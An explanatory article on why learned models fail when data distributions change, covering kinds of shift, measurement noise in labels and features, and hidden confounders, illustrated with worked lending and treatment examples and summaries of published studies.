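# Why learned models fail on new objects: distribution shift and dependencies that change over time

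## What a learned dependence is and what it assumes about new objects

A learned model is a rule that a computer fits to past cases to predict an outcome from things people can measure beforehand. Banks use such rules to guess which borrowers will default, and hospitals use them to guess which patients have a disease. The rule usually stays the same after training, but people may apply it to cases from another year, another town or another kind of customer. Researchers call a difference between the training cases and the later ones distribution shift. It is one of several reasons a model that did well in testing can do badly in use.

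### Objects, features, outcomes

In lending, for example, each loan applicant is an object. The lender records features of the applicant, written X, such as income or a missed payment in the past year, and later learns the outcome, Y, which is default or repayment. Statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies when learning from examples works, treats each pair (X, Y) as a random draw from a joint distribution P(X,Y), which describes how probable every combination of features and outcome is. Nobody observes P itself, and the lender has only a finite set of past loans.

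Suppose the lender records a single feature, and that 1,000 typical applicants look like this. Five hundred have a clean record, and 20 of them default. The other 500 have a missed payment, and 100 of them default. The probability that an applicant has a missed payment and also defaults is then 10%, and there are two ways to build that number up:

- P(X)P(Y|X): half of applicants have a missed payment, and a fifth of those default (0.5 × 0.2).
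- P(Y)P(X|Y): 12% of applicants default, and five-sixths of the defaulters have a missed payment (0.12 × 0.833).

The two versions are mathematically equal, but each isolates different things that might change. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, choose between them according to the direction of causation. They start from P(X) when the features cause the outcome, as they believe is the case in credit card fraud, and from P(Y) when the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, doubt that real tasks divide so neatly, since some features may be causes of the outcome, some may be effects of it, and some may only share a cause with it. The lender's data look like that kind of mixture.

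The dependence is the conditional distribution P(Y|X), which in the lender's case gives a 4% chance of default after a clean record and 20% after a missed payment. Training gives the lender a learned dependence, which is an estimate of those probabilities. Even the true dependence rarely determines an individual outcome. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) gives the example of guessing a person's sex from height. If 60% of people who are 1.70 metres tall are male, any rule using height alone will be wrong about at least 40% of them.

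To grade a rule, we choose a loss, which is a number for how bad each prediction was. It might be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, or the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome. The expected error of a rule f, also called its risk, is its average loss over objects drawn from the distribution P: R(f) = E[loss(Y, f(X))]. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf stress that the standard theory makes no assumption about the shape of P. It does assume that the examples are independent draws from a single P that does not change over time.

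### What a test set guarantees

Without P, the lender cannot compute the expected error, but can estimate it by setting aside some past loans at random before training and scoring the finished rule on them. LORIA's *Estimating the risk with a test sample*, a teaching page from a French computing laboratory, calls independence the "warranty" of this procedure. The test loans must play no part in training, including the choice of settings. If this condition holds, then by the law of large numbers the average loss on the test loans approaches the expected error as their number grows. Lecture slides from the Czech Technical University show a rule with a true error of 17% scoring 15.6% on 1,000 test cases. A gap that size is ordinary, because the standard error with 1,000 cases is about 1.2 percentage points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many cases.

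The guarantee is useful and easy to obtain, but it covers only the average over new objects from the same distribution, not a particular applicant or a small subgroup. It no longer holds if the next applicants come from a different distribution. Practitioners in credit scoring have long known this. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, quotes one of them, Hoadley, who says that people mean the test sample to represent the future population, but it "is usually a random sample of the current population".

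Hand had data to show for it: 92,258 customers of a large UK bank who took out unsecured two-year loans between 1993 and 1997, with 17 features each. Just under 9% turned out bad. He took a rule built on data from just before the period, left its coefficients alone, and watched its misclassification rate worsen over the following years. The rule had not changed, so the customers must have. (His plot cannot tell whether the mix of customers moved or the meaning of their features did, a distinction that matters a good deal later on.)

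### Four parts of the error on a new object

Call the training data the source and the later data the target. Write R_S and R_T for expected error on each. Let f* be the best possible rule on the source, g the best rule within the family of models the lender is willing to fit, and f the rule the lender actually ends up with. Then

R_T(f) = R_S(f*) + [R_S(g) − R_S(f*)] + [R_S(f) − R_S(g)] + [R_T(f) − R_S(f)].

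This decomposition holds by algebra, since the intermediate terms cancel, but each piece has its own cause. R_S(f*) is the spread of outcomes among objects with identical features. The next two pieces are the approximation error and the estimation error. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) takes this split of the avoidable error from Bottou and Bousquet. The last piece is the error added by moving from source to target.

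Suppose the lender measures loss as the squared gap between the forecast probability and the result, counting default as 1 and repayment as 0. It uses a very crude family of models, in which each model forecasts a single default rate for everybody. The best such rate is 12%, but a small sample happens to give 15%. Then a recession raises the default rate after a missed payment from 20% to 40%, while the rate after a clean record stays at 4%.

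| Part of the error | In the example | Size | Does more source data reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of outcomes | Some clean-record applicants default, many with a missed payment repay | 0.0992 | No |
| Limits of the model class | One rate for all, where the truth is 4% and 20% | 0.0064 | Not directly |
| Estimation from finite data | 15% instead of 12% | 0.0009 | Yes |
| Change between source and target | 20% becomes 40% | 0.0700 | No, and it can grow |
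| Total | | 0.1765 | |

Of the 0.07 that the recession adds, 0.04 is extra spread, because outcomes are harder to predict at a 40% risk than at a 20% risk. Even a perfectly updated rule would have this extra error. The other 0.03 comes from using an outdated rule. The change can also be negative if the new applicants are easier to predict.

In *Epistemic Errors of Imperfect Multitask Learners When Distributions Shift*, Sloman, Caprio and Kaski (2025) divide the avoidable part of the error in much the same way, into model restrictions, data scarcity and distribution shift, and prove a bound that adds the three. In their example, someone modelling healthcare outcomes in one location must choose between training on plentiful records from other, somewhat dissimilar places and training on the few local ones. The plentiful records reduce the error from scarcity but add error from shift.

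### Which parts more data can reduce

Estimation error shrinks as the number of examples grows. Error from the limits of the model class doesn't shrink with more examples alone, but with enough data the lender can use a richer class, such as one with a separate rate for each payment history, which in the example removes the 0.0064 entirely. More rows don't reduce the spread, but it might shrink if the lender added columns recording causes of default it had left out, or measured the existing columns more accurately.

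When source and target differ, whether extra data help depends on where they come from. Young (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* with a simple construction in which objects fall into two regions. In the first, every outcome is a fair coin flip, and all the training data come from there. In the second, every outcome equals a hidden bit, 0 or 1, fixed in advance. A million training examples from the first region reveal nothing about the bit, but a single example from the second reveals it completely. Young also shows that if a small share of the training data comes from the second region, say one example in 10,000, a model would need on the order of 10,000 examples before the data helped much. The construction is extreme because its two regions have nothing in common, whereas real source data usually carry some information about the target.

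More source data can even increase error on the target. If the lender above collects more loans from before the recession, its estimate settles at 12%, the correct rate for that period. Error on the source falls from 0.1065 to 0.1056, but error on the target rises from 0.1765 to 0.1816, because the mistaken estimate of 15% happened to be closer to the new rate.

Something similar happens in large real datasets. Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026), in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, trained models on eight real tables, including weather records, flight delays and restaurant cooking times, with training sets from 10,000 to around ten million rows. They tested each model on held-out rows from the training distribution and on shifted data, mostly from later periods. More training data mostly improved both scores. But from about a million rows upward, neural networks whose settings were tuned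 on the training distribution could keep improving there while getting worse on the shifted data, most clearly in the weather, flight and cooking tasks. Tuning on shifted data instead generally kept performance on shifted data stable or improving.

Language models may be a partial exception. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found in its experiments that more text helped, whatever its distribution, if the model was large enough and trained for long enough. The paper hypothesizes that language models cope well with a change in the kind of text, but have trouble with text in which the relationship to be learned is different or wrong. This distinction also matters for other learned models.

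### Kinds of shift, and two meanings of "concept drift"

Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, an advertising campaign brings in more applicants with missed payments, but the default rate is still 20% for applicants with missed payments and 4% for those without. Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, defaulters become twice as common, but five-sixths of them still have a missed payment. Conditional shift is a change in P(Y|X), such as the rise in the default rate from 20% to 40% among applicants with missed payments during the recession.

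These categories overlap. If defaulters double from 12% to 24% of applicants and nothing else about them changes, the default rate after a missed payment rises from 20% to about 37% by Bayes' rule. Label shift therefore usually changes P(Y|X) as well, though that change follows from the new default rate alone.

The names are less settled than the definitions. Moreno-Torres and colleagues, who call label shift "prior probability shift", collected published definitions of covariate shift and found one under which P(Y|X) changes, although the term usually means that P(Y|X) stays the same. "Concept drift" is more ambiguous because it has two widely used meanings. The narrow meaning is a change in P(Y|X). *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on software that predicts students' answers, uses this meaning and adds the condition that P(X) does not change. The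 broad meaning is any change over time in P(X,Y). *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) reports that most existing definitions are of this kind. Researchers who use the broad meaning commonly call a change in P(Y|X) "real" drift and a change in P(X) alone "virtual" drift.

Webb and colleagues trace the broad meaning to an older idea of a concept as a function that assigns one outcome to each set of features. Such a function cannot describe two applicants with identical records but different outcomes, and later writers replaced it with a probability distribution, eventually the full joint distribution. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, adopt the broad meaning partly because many others already had, and partly because changes in P(X) and P(Y|X) often occur together. Read and Žliobaitė (2022), in *Learning from Data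 Streams*, add that the change must be unforeseeable, so the usual temperature change between summer and winter does not count.

The definition matters because a bank told that its model has "concept drift" may need new default rates, or may only have a new mix of customers for whom the old rates are still correct. From here on, concept drift means conditional shift over time.

### Overfitting needs no shift

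A rule overfits when it follows accidents of its training sample. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf imagine measuring the force needed to drag objects of various weights across a rough surface. A wiggly curve can pass through every point, while a straight line misses most of them slightly. If the true relationship is a straight line, the curve has zero training error but a large expected error, even though the surface and the kind of objects stay the same between training and use. In the split above, overfitting belongs to the estimation error, and more data from the same source can reduce it.

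Overfitting can be distinguished from distribution shift by comparing a model's error on the training data, held-out source data, and target data. Much higher error on the held-out data than on the training data suggests overfitting. If the error is much higher on the target data than on the held-out data, by more than chance would explain, that suggests shift.

Hand's second comparison on the bank's loans shows why the difference matters. He trained a simple linear rule and a more complex decision tree on the odd-numbered customers among the first 5,000, then scored both on even-numbered customers up to the 60,000th. No test customer had appeared in training, so overfitting could not inflate either rule's score. The tree clearly did better at first, but its lead faded at around the 40,000th customer. Because the loans lasted two years, a bank that waited for the outcomes of its first 5,000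 customers could not have used the tree before roughly the 40,000th, just as its lead was fading.

The tree did better early on because it had picked up detail that was true of those customers at that time. Hand argues that such fine detail is less likely to last than the coarse pattern a linear rule captures. One bank's loans are weak evidence for a general claim, but Rubachev and colleagues found much the same thing twenty years later, after training 95,700 neural networks of different sizes. Larger networks did better on held-out source data, and their advantage grew with the amount of training data. But extra size helped little on shifted data, where a network of around 100,000 parameters was already about as good as any on most of the tables. Testing on held-out source data cannot reveal this weakness, because the extra detail is correct there.

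## Measurement noise

Comparing a model's error on source and target data only works if the records are correct, but real records contain mistakes. For example, a clerk may enter a repaid loan as a default, or an applicant may misremember their income. Measurement noise is the difference between a recorded value and the true one. Its effects depend on whether it is in the outcome or a feature, and on whether the amount stays the same between training and use.

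### Flipped outcomes

Suppose applicants with certain features truly default with probability p, and a clerk enters the wrong outcome with probability r, whatever the features and whichever outcome is true. A recorded default is either a true default entered correctly or a repayment entered wrongly, so its probability is

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = (1 − 2r)p + r.

This pulls every probability towards one half. If r is 5%, the lender's 4% default rate after a clean record looks like 8.6%, and the 20% rate after a missed payment looks like 23%. As long as r is below one half, riskier applicants still look riskier. The recorded probability is also above one half exactly when the true one is, so a rule that guesses the more likely outcome needs no correction.

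Most lenders, though, refuse loans at risks below 50%. A lender that refuses anyone above 8% would turn away applicants with clean records, whose true risk is 4%. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove that a cut-off of t on the true probability has to become t + r(1 − 2t) on the recorded probability, which is 12.2% here. A cut-off of one half stays the same, but to correct any other, the lender has to know r.

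Their result also covers flip rates that vary with the features. The more likely outcome stays the same if, for any given features, the rate is below one half and equal for both outcomes. It can change when the rate also depends on the true outcome. For example, a scan might miss 30% of tumours in patients with dense tissue and never report a tumour that isn't there. If such a patient has a 60% chance of a tumour, the recorded chance is 42%, and a model trained on the records will predict no tumour. The records are right for patients whose tissue is easy to scan, so no single cut-off suits both groups. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) describes noise that depends on the features as a more realistic model of annotation mistakes than purely random flips.

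Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, treat the problem as a conditional shift, with the noisy records as the source and the true outcomes as the target. For a two-valued outcome, they prove that if the more likely recorded outcome is the wrong one to predict for a share ε of objects, any method trained only on the noisy records will, in the worst case, add at least ε/2 to the error rate. More records do not help with those objects. For the others, noise only slows learning. By their bound, if 20% of outcomes are flipped at random, a model needs about 2.8 times as many examples for the same guarantee. They also show that ordinary training, which ignores the noise, is close to the best possible in the worst case.

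These guarantees assume a flexible enough family of models. Menon and colleagues cite Long and Servedio, who showed in 2008 that even random label flips can make some common methods for fitting a linear rule perform little better than guessing.

Noise in the test outcomes also distorts the measured error. If each binary outcome is flipped at random with probability r, a rule with a true error rate of e has a measured error rate of (1 − 2r)e + r. A rule that is wrong about 10% of cases every year therefore has a measured error rate of 10.8% in a year when clerks misrecord 1% of outcomes, and 18% in a year when they misrecord 10%. Only the record-keeping has changed, but the increase looks like distribution shift in the customers.

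### Label errors in test sets

Random label flips don't change how models rank, except by chance, but real labeling mistakes follow patterns that models can learn. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for mistakes in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. They used an algorithm to flag examples whose labels were unlikely according to a trained model's predictions. Five crowd workers then judged each flagged example, or a random sample of the flagged examples in the two largest datasets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

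By this count, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, ranging from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to 10% for a huge collection of doodles. ImageNet's validation set, which has 50,000 photos each given one of 1,000 labels, had 2,916 errors, or about 6%. Experts later checked photos that the algorithm had not flagged and found problems with 16% of them, which would put the total nearer 20%. More than half of these additional photos showed two of the labelled things, so the share of labels that were simply wrong is lower than 20%.

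Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 image models on ImageNet as a whole. But it nearly reversed their ranking on the mislabelled photos for which the workers agreed on a replacement. NASNet, a large model, fell from first to 29th, and the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suspect that the larger models had learned the labellers' habitual mistakes. A model closely related to ResNet-18 had flagged these photos and proposed the replacement labels, which probably exaggerates the effect.

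Newer work avoids that problem. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had seven trained annotators relabel the entire validation set from scratch. About 12% of the old labels were wrong, a third of the photos showed things from several classes, and 3.8% showed nothing from any class. The old and new labels disagree on 2,763 photos with a single class. EVA-02, an image model trained with ImageNet's labels, is right on about 36% of these, while GPT-5.4, a general-purpose language model that accepts images, is right on about 46%. Where the labels agree, EVA-02 is right on 97% and GPT-5.4 on 81%. One would expect this pattern if models trained on ImageNet learn some of its labeling mistakes, although the annotators saw suggestions from other models, which may have influenced them.

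The newest follow-up, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, November 2026), examines test sets that researchers build by keeping only the cases current models get wrong. It uses the new annotations to check the 1,892 ImageNet photos that all 66 classifiers in one comparison had missed. Of those with a settled annotation, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all photos. In ImageNet-Hard, a published test set of this kind, 32% of the photos taken from ImageNet have no correct answer among those the test accepts. Even so, scoring by the corrected labels raised the best model's accuracy only from 64.3% to 65.3%, and no model in the top ten moved by more than two places. ImageNet-A, another such set, had about 10% wrong labels in a small sample, no more than ImageNet itself. For that set, people picked out clear photos after the filtering.

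ImageNet's rankings may be unusually stable when label errors are corrected. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) compared systems that turn questions into database queries, and found only a weak correlation between their rankings before and after annotation errors were corrected.

### Noise in a feature

Let T be the true value of a feature and X the recorded one, so that X = T + U, where U is a random error that averages zero and is unrelated to T or to the outcome. Let the outcome be Y = 2T + e, where e is outcome noise, and measure T and Y from their averages so that no intercept is needed. The least-squares slope of Y on X is Cov(X,Y)/Var(X). Because U has nothing to do with Y, the covariance is 2Var(T). But Var(X) is Var(T) + Var(U), so

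fitted slope = 2 × Var(T) / [Var(T) + Var(U)].

The fraction that multiplies the true slope is called the attenuation factor. With a feature variance of 4 and a noise variance of 1, it is 4/5, so a true slope of 2 gives a fitted slope of 1.6. Collecting more data of the same quality brings the estimate closer to 1.6, not to 2.

For prediction, 1.6 is the right slope. A recorded value far above the average is usually high partly because the true value is high and partly because the error happened to be positive. If T and U both follow normal distributions, objects with a recorded value of 5 have an average true value of 4, and so an average outcome of 8, which is 1.6 × 5. The true slope would predict 10. Beyond the outcome noise, a rule with slope b has a squared error of

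(2 − b)²Var(T) + b²Var(U),

which is 3.2 for a slope of 1.6 and 4 for a slope of 2. As a causal effect, however, 1.6 is wrong. Someone who raises the true value by one unit raises the outcome by 2.

*Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) notes that noise in one feature generally biases the slopes of the others too, unless they are uncorrelated with that feature. Suppose the lender adds a second, perfectly measured feature with a variance of 1, which has no effect on the outcome but has a correlation of 0.5 with T. The fitted slope on X drops to 1.5, and the second feature gets a slope of 0.5 because it carries some information about T that the noisy record lacks. These slopes are again good for prediction but misleading about causes.

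Luijken, Song and Groenwold (2022) state in *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* that a model trained on predictors measured with error can still predict correctly in a new setting, provided that the degree of measurement error there is similar to that in the training data.

### A change of instrument

Suppose someone replaces the instrument with a cheaper one whose noise variance is 4. The attenuation factor falls to one half and the best slope to 1.0. The old rule, with slope 1.6, now has a squared error of 10.88, while the best rule achieves 8. Of the 7.68 increase in the old rule's error, 4.8 comes from lost information, which only better measurement can restore, and 2.88 comes from the outdated slope, which refitting would correct.

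| Situation | Var(T) | Var(U) | Best slope | Error of best rule | Error of old rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 4 | 1 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Noisier instrument | 4 | 4 | 1.0 | 8 | 10.88 |
| Perfect instrument | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Less varied objects | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 | 2.72 |

A better instrument also makes the old rule outdated. The old rule's error falls from 3.2 to 0.64, but a refitted rule would have no error beyond the outcome noise.

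Medical statisticians have studied this problem most closely. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* lists reasons why measurements differ between hospitals, including test kits and scanners from different manufacturers and readings that depend on the clinician's judgement. A research team may average several blood pressure readings taken under standard conditions, while a busy clinic takes one.

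Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, simulated 432 such situations, with 2,000 patients for fitting each model and 2,000 for testing it. They measured, among other things, the calibration slope, which is found by fitting the actual outcomes to the model's predictions. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too close to the average. (In the example above, the slope is 1.0/1.6, or about 0.63, for the noisier instrument and 1.25 for the perfect one.) Models with one feature had a median slope of 0.38 when only the random error was larger at use than in training, and 3.1 when it was smaller. In the second case, the models became better at distinguishing sick patients from healthy ones, even though the risks they predicted were badly off. Calibration was fine when the error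 was the same in both settings.

The designers of a simulation can choose how large the noise is. In *Changing predictor measurement procedures affected the performance of prediction models*, Luijken, Wynants and colleagues (2020) instead used data from real patients: 5,914 women with a growth near the ovary, 19,866 people with bowel cancer who had a test for an inherited mutation, and 75 women in early pregnancy. For each of nine pairs of procedures that measure the same feature, they fitted a model with one procedure and tested it with the other, in both directions. The patients stayed the same, so a change in patients could not explain the results.

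The calibration slope ranged from 0.50 to 1.67. Both extremes came from swapping blood and urine measurements of a pregnancy hormone in the group of 75, where the uncertainty is very wide. In the two large groups, most slopes were between 0.94 and 1.08. The worst slope in those groups was 0.71, for a model fitted to tumour measurements capped at 50 millimetres and then applied to uncapped ones. Another model was fitted to family histories that included second-degree relatives. When it was given histories of first-degree relatives only, the actual odds of a mutation were about 50% higher than it predicted. Many of these swaps change how a measurement is defined rather than adding random noise, and measurements probably often change this way in practice.

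In the large groups, a model's ability to rank patients by risk barely changed, so a hospital that checked only the ranking would have missed the problem. Models that used the second procedure for both fitting and testing usually did about as well as the originals. The exception was again the hormone test, where urine was less informative than blood. Luijken and colleagues recommend measuring features the same way in use as in training, and warn that statistical corrections meant to recover the true slope can make the mismatch worse.

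### The same instrument, different objects

The last row of the table shows a less obvious problem: the best slope can change even when the instrument and the effect of T on Y stay the same. The true values now vary less, with a variance of 1 instead of 4, so the attenuation factor falls to one half and the best slope is 1.0. A recorded value of 5 now goes with an average true value of 2.5 rather than 4, because true values near 5 have become rare and a large error is a more likely explanation.

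This is covariate shift in the true feature. But the model has only the recorded feature X, and P(Y|X) has changed, so for the model this is conditional shift.

The same thing happens with the lender's yes-or-no feature. Suppose the credit file is wrong for 10% of applicants who have missed a payment and 10% of those who haven't. When half of applicants have truly missed a payment, 18.4% of those with a recorded missed payment default. If only 10% have truly missed one, half of the recorded missed payments are mistakes and the default rate drops to 12%, even though applicants who truly missed a payment are as risky as before. Covariate shift corrections that assume P(Y|X) stays fixed would not fix this. Outcome noise does not cause the problem, because (1 − 2r)p + r does not depend on how common each kind of applicant is.

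Monitoring the error may not reveal the change either. In the table, the old rule's error falls from 3.2 to 2.72 when the objects become less varied, even though its slope is now much too steep. The variance of the recorded values, X, is more informative. A noisier instrument and a less varied population both lower the best slope to 1.0, but the noisier instrument raises the variance of X from 5 to 8, while the less varied population lowers it to 2. If the dependence on the true value may also have changed, it helps to measure some objects twice, because the difference between two readings of the same object depends only on the noise.

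## Unmeasured causes

A hidden variable is a cause of the outcome that is not among the measured features. One example is the true value behind a noisy record. Others are not recorded at all. A lender's table may have no column for the state of the economy, and a hospital's may not show how ill each patient was on arrival.

Write u for a value of the hidden variable. By the law of total probability,

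P(Y|X) = Σ_u P(Y|X,u) P(u|X).

The dependence P(Y|X) is therefore an average of the outcome probabilities P(Y|X,u) for each hidden value u, weighted by P(u|X), which is how common that value is among objects with features X. If the weights change, the average usually changes too, even if every P(Y|X,u) stays the same. This happened with the faulty credit files, where the hidden variable was the applicant's true payment history.

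### The lender and the economy

Now suppose the lender records only whether an applicant's income is steady or irregular, but the default rate also depends on whether the economy is expanding or in recession.

| Income | Expansion | Recession | Training data, 10% recession | Later data, 50% recession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 2% | 6% | 2.4% | 4% |
| Irregular | 8% | 30% | 10.2% | 19% |

The model learns the rates in the training column. For irregular incomes, that rate is 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 30% = 10.2%. As long as one case in ten comes from a recession, these rates are correct on average, and the hidden variable only slightly increases the spread of outcomes. The expected squared error for irregular incomes is 0.0916, and recording the state of the economy would lower it to 0.0872.

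When recessions make up half of the cases, the true default rates are 4% and 19%, although none of the four underlying rates has changed. If a repaid loan earns $12 and a default costs $88, a lender breaks even at a default rate of 12%. A lender that accepts anyone below that rate accepts everybody under the learned rates, but should now refuse applicants with irregular incomes. Loans to these applicants earned $1.80 each on average in the training data and now lose $7. They lose money on average once recessions exceed about 18% of cases. A lender that recorded the state of the economy could accept these applicants only during expansions, and would earn $3.60 per such applicant, accepted or not, in the training data and $2 later.

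A recession also affects all borrowers at once, so in a given month the true rate for irregular incomes is either 8% or 30%, never 10.2%. The errors a recession causes therefore all go in the same direction. Private savings are also hidden from the lender, but they vary from one applicant to the next, so over a thousand loans the differences mostly average out.

### When the hidden cause also affects the features

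Recessions probably also make incomes irregular, which would make the economy a confounder, a variable that influences both the features and the outcome. To add this effect to the example, we can keep the four default rates but assume that 20% of applicants have irregular incomes in an expansion and 30% in a recession.

| | 10% recession | 50% recession |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with irregular incomes, P(X) | 21% | 25% |
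| Applicants who default, P(Y) | 4.2% | 8.2% |
| Default rate for irregular incomes, P(Y\|X) | 11.1% | 21.2% |
| Defaulters with irregular incomes, P(X\|Y) | 55.7% | 64.6% |

All the distributions the lender can measure have changed. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Shift Happens* that a change in a hidden confounder can move them all together, so neither covariate shift nor label shift describes the result.

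Corrections for covariate shift or label shift then give wrong results. *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues, 2022) shows that a covariate shift correction keeps an error "regardless of the amount of data", and that a label shift correction also has an error. In the example, the true default rate among applicants with irregular incomes is 21.2% after the shift. Someone who assumes covariate shift leaves that rate at 11.1%. Someone who assumes label shift tries to explain the rise in irregular incomes from 21% to 25% by a rise in defaulters, which would require a default rate of 15.2% among all applicants and implies a rate of 34% among those with irregular incomes.

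### A treatment that looks harmful

A confounder can reverse the direction of a relationship. Suppose a treatment raises the chance of recovery by 10 percentage points in both mild and severe cases. Half of all patients have severe cases, but doctors mostly treat those patients, so 80% of treated patients have severe cases, compared with 20% of untreated patients.

| | Mild patients | Severe patients | All, when doctors favour severe cases | All, when severity plays no part |
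|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 90% | 50% | 58% | 70% |
| Untreated | 80% | 40% | 72% | 60% |

If the records leave out severity, treated patients recover less often than untreated ones, 58% against 72%. These figures predict recovery correctly as long as doctors keep choosing patients in the same way, but they are harmful as advice. A hospital that stopped treating people would lower the chance of recovery by 10 points for every patient it would otherwise have treated, and recovery among all patients would fall from 65% to 60%. If the hospital instead starts treating patients regardless of severity, 70% of treated patients and 60% of untreated patients recover, so the model is wrong even in predicting which group recovers more often. The rates change because P(u|X), the share of severe patients within each group, changes, even though the overall share of severe patients stays the same.

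Barboza and colleagues use the same three variables to describe a different change, in how ill the patients are. If 80% of all patients were severe and doctors still treated 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones, recovery would be 52% among the treated and 60% among the untreated. The apparent harm would shrink from 14 percentage points to 8, although the treatment works as before.

The treatment's average benefit is the same in both hospitals only because mild and severe patients gain equally. If it added 20 points for severe patients and nothing for mild ones, the average benefit would be 10 points where half the patients are severe and 16 points where 80% are. *Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies* (2025) deals with this kind of difference, where effects vary between places because the hidden variable is distributed differently, not because the treatment acts differently.

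Reddy and colleagues produced a reversal in a simulation with several environments, each with a different average level of a hidden confounder. The outcome rose with the feature inside every environment, but a line fitted to the pooled data sloped downwards. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. When the model also received summary statistics of the feature in each environment, such as its mean, the slope had the right sign again. (Reddy and colleagues argue that hidden confounding also defeats methods that search for relationships shared by all environments.)

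### Why more records of the same features don't help

A default rate of 10.2% may be a mixture of 8% and 30%, or every applicant with an irregular income may have a risk of 10.2%. A shuffled table with only incomes and outcomes looks the same in both cases. With 10,000 such loans the lender knows the average to within a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, and with a million to within 0.03. The extra rows make the estimate of 10.2% more precise, but the lender still can't separate it into 8% and 30%, or tell that the rate would be 19% if recessions became more common.

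The treatment records are ambiguous in the same way. Recovery rates of 58% with treatment and 72% without would also arise if severity had no influence on who was treated and the treatment lowered recovery by 14 points. Barboza and colleagues note that when the confounder is unseen, observational data alone cannot establish that the treatment's effect has stayed the same. An experiment in which doctors assigned the treatment at random could distinguish the two explanations. Recovery would be 70% with treatment and 60% without if severity had influenced who was treated in the records, but 58% and 72% if the treatment was harmful.

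The lender can't assign recessions at random, but it may have kept the dates of its loans. With 1,000 irregular-income loans a month, chance moves the monthly default rate about 0.9 points above or below 8%, so a month at 30% is clear evidence that something unrecorded has changed. Shuffling the loans before setting some aside as a test set discards this evidence. It also makes loans from recessions about equally common in the training and test sets, so the test doesn't reveal the problem.

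Even if the lender knows the date of each loan, it has little idea how common recessions will be in future, because a million loans from one decade can provide a lot of evidence about borrowers while covering only one recession.

### Hidden contexts that return

Machine learning researchers described this problem in the 1990s as "hidden context". *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* (Widmer and Kubat, 1996) gives the example of "mild weather", which means different temperatures in Siberia and Central Africa. Someone who learns the phrase from thermometer readings in one place will misapply it in the other.

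Their practical example is a program Kubat had built to share work among the computers in a cluster. It had to detect when a machine was overloaded so that the machine could pass on some of its work. The program had access only to the lengths of the processor and disk queues. Whether a given queue length indicated overload depended on the kind of work in the queue, such as how often the jobs used the disk and how much memory they needed, and the program had no data on these factors.

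Widmer and Kubat observed that contexts can return, as seasons do, or as rooms do for a robot moving around a building. When an old value of u returns, the old P(Y|X,u) is correct again, and a learner that has discarded it must relearn it. One of their FLORA programs therefore stored old rules and tested them against recent examples whenever a change seemed likely. They expected a returning context to be similar but not identical to its earlier version, as with fashion. The program had no preset number of contexts, and in a test with three, it usually stored between four and seven.

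Forgetting still reduces the accuracy of current models. *Recall or Relearn?* (2026) tested TabPFN v2, a model that makes predictions from a set of example rows without being retrained. In three artificial data streams, a relationship between features and outcomes disappeared and later returned. When the model's examples were the most recent rows, its accuracy just after the return was between 17% and 51%. With stored rows from the earlier period, its accuracy was at least 99%. Discarding all old rows as soon as a change was detected also worked in this test. The benefit of stored rows depended on knowing where each context began and ended. In eight other streams, using stored rows beat a fresh start by about 3 percentage points, but did almost 4 points worse than a fresh start when the boundaries between contexts fell 200 rows inside the stored segments.

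### Recovering contexts from old data

Harries, Sammut and Horn (1998), in *Extracting Hidden Context*, tried to find the boundaries between contexts in data that an organisation had already collected. They define a context as an attribute whose values tend to stay the same over stretches of another attribute, usually time. A recession fits this definition, but an applicant's savings do not.

SPLICE, a method by Harries and colleagues, first trains a decision tree with time as an extra feature. For stock prices, the tree might use one indicator before a certain year and another afterwards. That describes the past well, but future dates all fall into the last branch, so the tree would never use the earlier rule again even if the old conditions returned. Harries and colleagues therefore treat each split on time as a possible change of context. They test the rules from each interval on the other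 intervals, group the intervals on which the same rules do well, and train a new tree on each group without time as a feature.

They tested this on artificial objects that varied in size, colour and shape. One of three hidden rules, such as "small and red", decided which objects were positive. Only one rule applied at a time, and each applied during two separate periods, so the context changed five times. The first tree split the series into twelve intervals instead of six. Grouping the intervals corrected most of this error, and the method recovered all three rules but also produced a wrong one. When the data were noisy and old contexts returned many times, the first tree missed more of the changes and the results got worse. A second version, which repeatedly reassigned each example to the rule that worked best on its neighbours in time, improved as contexts returned more often. This version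 did about as well when it started from random intervals.

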